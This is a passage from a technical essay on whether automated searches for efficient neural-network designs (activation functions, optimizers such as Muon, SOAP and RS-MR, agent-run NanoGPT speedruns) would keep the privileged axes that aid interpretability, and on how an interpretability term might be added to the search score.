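Sarkar and Deka then distilled the model into students of five widths. The narrower students matched the teacher's predictions less well. The theory predicts this, but a lack of parameters would have the same effect. Broad properties, such as whether a text is in French, could still be read from the 128-dimensional student almost as accurately as from the teacher. The missing features may therefore be mostly rare or specific ones, but the researchers didn't look for individual features in the students.

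Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that distilled students suppressed rare features more than similar networks trained without a teacher, and relied on a smaller set of features. Korznikov and colleagues trained their student layer to reproduce the teacher's whole output, which left it less room to do this. A small language model has to predict only the next token, so it can drop features that rarely help. Each of its neurons might then represent no more features than a neuron in a larger model.

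## What a search for the lowest loss per FLOP would select

Researchers increasingly use programs to design parts of neural networks. A program proposes many variants of an optimizer or a layer, trains a small model with each, and builds on the ones that score best. If the score is loss per FLOP, meaning how low a loss a design reaches with a given amount of arithmetic, it doesn't measure whether people can interpret single coordinates. Even so, the searches published so far have kept the elementwise functions that give MLP neurons their axes. The residual stream's axes are harder to predict because they depend on which optimizer the search selects.

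### The argument that search would erase the axes

One can argue from three premises that automated design would remove privileged axes:

1. The search scores designs only on efficiency, so it doesn't protect properties that have no effect on efficiency.
2. Basis alignment is a side effect of components that people chose for other reasons, and it doesn't make a network more efficient.
3. Some designs without privileged axes are at least as efficient as current ones.

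A long enough search would then come across such a design, and nothing in the score would favour going back.

But the score would not favour removing the axes either. A search that starts from a network with privileged axes keeps them until an improvement happens to remove them, and a later improvement can bring them back. The premises imply that the axes would be permanently removed only if designs without privileged axes are more efficient, or greatly outnumber the others among efficient designs.

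A search for the lowest loss per FLOP could plausibly remove the privileged basis of the residual stream. OrthoAdam trains about as well as Adam without producing heavy-tailed activations, and Muon reaches the same loss as Adam with less compute. There is less reason to expect the search to remove the neurons' privileged basis. The elementwise function that creates the neuron axes also does the layer's nonlinear computation, so the axes can't simply be removed, and no one has shown that a language model with isotropic layers can match an ordinary one.

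### A rotated stream gets the same score

Rotating the residual stream changes neither the loss nor the number of operations if the weights compensate for the rotation, so a search for the lowest loss per FLOP would not directly select for or against features that align with the residual stream's axes. Whether the features align depends on which components are efficient for other reasons, and whether those components favour the axes.

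Optimizers that ignore the axes can do better or worse than those that depend on them. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 1.1-billion-parameter model with different optimizers and measured prediction error in bits per byte. Muon, which is rotation-equivariant, reached 0.803, while SGD with momentum, which is also rotation-equivariant, came last with 1.149. AdamW and Lion, which depend on the axes, reached 0.898 and 0.920. In the matrix-recovery task, a rotation-equivariant optimizer that Singh built did worse than Adam, with an error of 0.61.

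A score that includes accuracy after rounding does depend on the axes. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf challenge, a trained model has to fit into 16 megabytes, so entrants round its weights. In one run of *Record* (2026), an entry from April, rounding raised the error from 1.090 to 1.102 bits per byte, so a model that lost no accuracy to rounding would score about 0.012 better. That is more than twice the improvement over Muon that Li and colleagues' search found, though the two models are very different.

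A search that scores 4-bit accuracy could select designs that prevent outliers during training, rotate the weights afterwards, or keep the outliers in known coordinates and correct for the errors they cause. Rotating afterwards requires the fewest changes, and researchers can undo it. The search would therefore probably remove outlier dimensions from the deployed model, but it might not change how training arranges the ordinary features.

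### What each operation costs

Elementwise functions have little hardware advantage over isotropic ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 4,096 weights in each of three matrices, so multiplying by them takes about 24,600 operations per token. Applying SiLU and multiplying the two branches takes perhaps ten more. An isotropic function would take about three: one to square the coordinate, one to add the square to the total and one to rescale the coordinate.

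An isotropic function would add little communication under tensor parallelism, which large models often use to split a layer's neurons across devices. Each device can apply an elementwise function to its own neurons without waiting for the others, whereas an isotropic function needs the length of the whole hidden vector. But because an isotropic function multiplies every coordinate by the same number, the devices can apply the down-projection first and rescale the result. They already have to add up their partial outputs after the down-projection, and each would only have to send one extra number per token, the squared length of its part of the hidden vector.

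No one appears to have published a speed comparison of the two kinds of layer in a large language model, but this arithmetic suggests that the difference would be small. The amount of nonlinearity each operation provides matters more. With almost the same compute, the elementwise function produces 14,336 nonlinear results per token in each Llama layer, while the isotropic function produces one.

The difference is larger for optimizers. In *MuonBP*, Khaled, Ozkara and colleagues (2026) count about 4 operations per weight for each Adam step. For Muon, the Newton-Schulz iteration takes about

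$$2K\left(2m + \frac{m^2}{n}\right)$$

operations per weight, where $K$ is the number of rounds, $m$ is the matrix's smaller dimension and $n$ its larger one. For a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix and five rounds, this is about 94,000. The rest of training takes about 6 operations per weight for every token, or 6 million for a batch of a million tokens. Muon therefore adds only about 1.6% to the arithmetic, and less with larger batches. For matrices four times as wide as they are tall, *Gram Newton-Schulz* needs 68% fewer operations than the usual implementation.

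Moving data between devices can take longer than the arithmetic. Adam updates each weight where it is stored, but Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix, so devices that hold parts of it have to exchange them first. Khaled and colleagues measured the effect on throughput, in trillions of operations per second on each GPU, for an 8-billion-parameter model split over eight devices.

| Optimizer | Throughput | Validation perplexity |
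|---|---|---|
| Adam | 117.30 | 14.47 |
| Muon | 105.09 | 12.90 |
| BlockMuon | 114.75 | 13.68 |
| MuonBP | 113.37 | 12.77 |

Muon ran about 10% slower than Adam. BlockMuon avoids exchanging data between devices by orthogonalizing each device's part of the matrix separately, but its perplexity was worse and rose to 24.68 at a higher learning rate. MuonBP does the same on most steps but orthogonalizes the whole matrix at regular intervals, typically every fifth step. It was only 3% slower than Adam and had the lowest perplexity.

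Whether these shortcuts bring back special axes depends on how the matrices are split across devices. Standard tensor parallelism splits the neurons but not the stream coordinates, so each device's part of the up-projection reads from every stream coordinate, and its part of the down-projection writes to every one. Rotating the stream rotates all the parts in the same way, so MuonBP still favours no stream axis.

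FSDP2, a memory-saving method, divides every matrix by rows instead. In the down-projection, each row corresponds to one stream coordinate, so a device might hold coordinates 1 to 512 out of 4,096. If MuonBP orthogonalizes this part separately, rotating those 512 coordinates among themselves doesn't affect training, but mixing them with another device's coordinates does. The hardware layout would then privilege groups of stream coordinates, but no axis within a group.

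### How the score changes the winner

Muon's advantage also seems to shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply gradients by matrices, but that their speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Earlier estimates put the saving at twofold, partly because many comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one common recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

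If Muon's speedup were also 1.1 times at 8 billion parameters, its 10% lower throughput would cancel it. Khaled and colleagues' results are more favourable to Muon, but its advantage also shrank as the models grew. Its perplexity was 32% lower than Adam's at 960 million parameters and 11% lower at 8 billion.

A search that scores loss per FLOP ignores the time spent moving data, so it would favour Muon more than a search that scores training time. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) adds budgets for memory, training tokens and gradient evaluations, and finds no optimizer that should replace AdamW in every setting. For example, an optimizer that only matches Adam per token can still be the better choice if its lower memory use allows larger batches.

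Longer training may favour optimizers other than Muon without making the residual stream's basis privileged again. *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon gave the largest speedup at a standard ratio of training data to model size, but SOAP overtook it at eight times that ratio. SOAP takes its axes from the gradients, and these axes rotate with the stream, so SOAP doesn't favour the coordinates in which the stream is stored.

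### What automated searches have found

The best-known searches found components that act on each coordinate separately. A 2017 search for activation functions found Swish, which had already been proposed as SiLU. Primer, an evolutionary search for more efficient transformers, found squared ReLU in 2021. A 2023 search over optimizer programs found Lion, which uses only the sign of each entry in its update.

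These results are weaker evidence about efficiency than they seem. The Swish search combined functions of a single number, so it could not have found a function of a whole vector. Likewise, a search limited to fixed nonlinear functions of single gradient entries could not find a rotation-equivariant optimizer.

*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent search with fewer restrictions. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the best programs found so far. A candidate could be any Python function that turned an array of activations into another of the same size, within a limit on FLOPs. The search started from ReLU and tested each candidate in small MLPs, which were trained on simple mathematical functions over one range of inputs and scored by their error on another range.

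AlphaEvolve first rediscovered known functions such as Swish and GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU. It then combined them with waves, as in

$$\text{GELU}(x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(\pi x)}{2\pi x}\right)$$

This function, GELU-Sinc, did better than ReLU on image classification, molecule data and a test of learned algorithms. Some later candidates used statistics of a whole batch, but the functions that worked well on other tasks were all elementwise. This is the best available evidence that an unrestricted search would keep neurons, but it is limited because the search started from ReLU, the language models' training data already included the standard functions, and the test networks were tiny.

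Li and colleagues used language-model agents to search for optimizers by proposing, testing and criticizing short programs. The building blocks included Adam's rescaling and Muon's orthogonalization. The winner, RS-MR, adds several steps to Muon and reached 0.7984 bits per byte, compared with Muon's 0.8029. It beat Muon at every checkpoint and used only 0.4% more optimizer memory.

One of the added steps depends on the axes. Before orthogonalizing the momentum matrix, RS-MR divides each row by its length. Suppose the rows are $(4,3)$ and $(0,1)$. Muon's update is then a clockwise rotation by 31 degrees, and dividing the rows by their lengths first changes the angle to 18 degrees. If we rotate the layer's outputs by 45 degrees, compute the update and rotate it back, Muon still gives 31 degrees, but the version with normalized rows gives 36 degrees instead of 18.

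Rotating the layer's inputs doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't change the length of any row. In the up-projection, where each row belongs to a neuron, normalizing the rows therefore favours no stream axis. In the down-projection, each row belongs to a stream coordinate, so normalizing the rows favours the stream's axes. NorMuon avoids this by rescaling the rows after orthogonalization instead. Xu's survey recommends choosing the update rule for each kind of parameter according to its symmetries, which would mean normalizing the rows of the up-projection but not those of the down-projection.

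RS-MR also divides each matrix into blocks and shrinks the update in any block where the update disagrees with the current gradient. This singles out groups of coordinates. Li and colleagues don't report how much each step contributed, so the axis-dependent steps may not be the reason for the improvement. They also didn't measure outlier dimensions, which could appear anyway because AdamW still trained the embeddings.

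### What language-model agents have adopted

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, classified the contest's 77 records up to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. People invented Muon for the third record, and early entrants took squared ReLU from published research. METR counted four records credited partly to AI agents. The changes in those four, such as faster code for computing the loss and a new learning-rate schedule, do not affect the axes.

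Optimising for speed can also favour removing neurons outright. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists dropping the first MLP layer as one of the later improvements. This saved 1.5 seconds, and the other MLP layers kept their neurons.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on a small model's training for two days. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. The improvements included new AdamW settings, wider attention windows and an added scale for normalized queries and keys, according to Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training*. None of these listed changes adds or removes special axes, and a single scale multiplies all directions equally.

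Another track of the speedrun fixes the model and data, so entrants can change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps, regardless of how much compute each step takes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code made about 10,000 runs on this track. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

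The agents mostly combined published methods. At different stages they used MuonEq, which normalizes the momentum matrix before orthogonalization, and NorMuon. Claude Code's final entry left out NorMuon and used SOAP for the MLP and attention value matrices. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, but the human record had fallen to 2,600.

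| Component | Who or what found it | Does it privilege axes? |
|---|---|---|
| Swish (SiLU) | People, then an automated search | Yes, those of the neurons |
| Squared ReLU | Evolutionary search (Primer) | Yes, those of the neurons |
| Lion | Program search | Yes, in every matrix it updates |
| GELU-Sinc | AlphaEvolve | Yes, those of the neurons |
| RS-MR | Language-model agents | Yes, including those of the stream |
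| Scale for queries and keys | Karpathy's agent | No, if it is a single number |
| Muon | People; agents adopted it | No |
| MuonEq with normalized rows | People; agents adopted it | Yes, including those of the stream |
| SOAP | People; agents adopted it | No, its axes follow the gradients |

None of these searches replaced elementwise functions with isotropic ones. The results for the residual stream are mixed, because agents build on Muon, which favours no axis, and then often add steps that favour particular axes. The agents also tended to add components and rarely tried removing old ones, so an axis-dependent step could remain after it stopped being useful. Since agents draw heavily on published methods, whether the stream has privileged axes may depend as much on what people publish as on what is most efficient.

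### Adding interpretability to the score

Developers who want to keep readable axes could add a term for them to the score. No published search for architectures or optimizers appears to have done this. A simple version would minimize

$$L + \lambda\,(1-A)$$

where $L$ is the loss at a fixed amount of compute, $A$ is a measure of alignment between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much loss the developers will accept in return. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, the search would accept a loss up to 0.01 higher if $A$ rose by 0.1.

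Better alignment in the residual stream needn't raise the loss, because developers can rotate a finished model's stream to whichever axes give the best $A$. But researchers could apply the same rotation to recorded activations, so a term for $A$ would reward convenience rather than a more interpretable network.

For neurons, the term would have to change what the network learns, which could raise the loss or the compute needed. Weight-sparse transformers have very readable circuits but need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models. Korznikov and colleagues made a milder change, limiting how many neurons can be active, but it still raised the loss. The main reason to try a search would be that it might find ways to make neurons readable with a smaller increase in compute or loss.

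Measuring $A$ also takes time. Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for their 10,000 runs, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. Computing excess kurtosis would add almost nothing to this, but tracing circuits or having a language model describe hundreds of neurons could make each run take much longer. Developers would therefore be tempted to use the fastest measures, which are also the easiest to score well on without making the network more readable.

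Excess kurtosis would be particularly easy to raise. A design could put a large constant in one stream coordinate and let the weights compensate for its effect on normalization. This wouldn't make any feature easier to find. If $A$ measured how well single coordinates match 50 grammatical labels, a design could reserve one coordinate for each label and leave every other feature spread across many coordinates. If $A$ measured how easily a language model can describe neurons, a design could add many neurons that each respond to one word and have almost no influence on the output.

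Searches have already produced designs that exploit the score in this way. The function Turbulent had about a third of ReLU's error on AlphaEvolve's own test data, but it reached 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 94.7% for ReLU. Vitvitskyi and colleagues attribute such failures to overfitting, since functions that use batch statistics can exploit quirks of the search's small datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar gap in a search for better probes, where results on held-out metrics lagged behind results on the metrics AlphaEvolve optimized. The researchers had to find out why before starting a larger run.

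Developers could reduce this risk by using a measure that takes little compute during the search, then testing the finalists with a different one that takes more. For example, they could rotate the finalists' neuron activations and check whether the circuits for tasks not used in the search become much larger. If they then used the results to guide another search, they would gradually start optimizing for these tasks too.

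They could also restrict which designs the search may propose. Li and colleagues' system already rejects invalid programs before training them. A similar check could apply a candidate's nonlinearity to random vectors and to rotated copies of them. If rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way, the function is isotropic and the search would reject the design. The check takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on what the network learns, so an outlier dimension that develops in training can't help a design pass.

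A candidate could still pass the check by adding a tiny elementwise term to an isotropic function, so the check would need to set a minimum size for the difference. Passing would also guarantee that the neurons have a privileged basis, but not that features align with it. At present, though, the check would not reduce efficiency, because the best language-model designs that people or programs have found already use elementwise functions.
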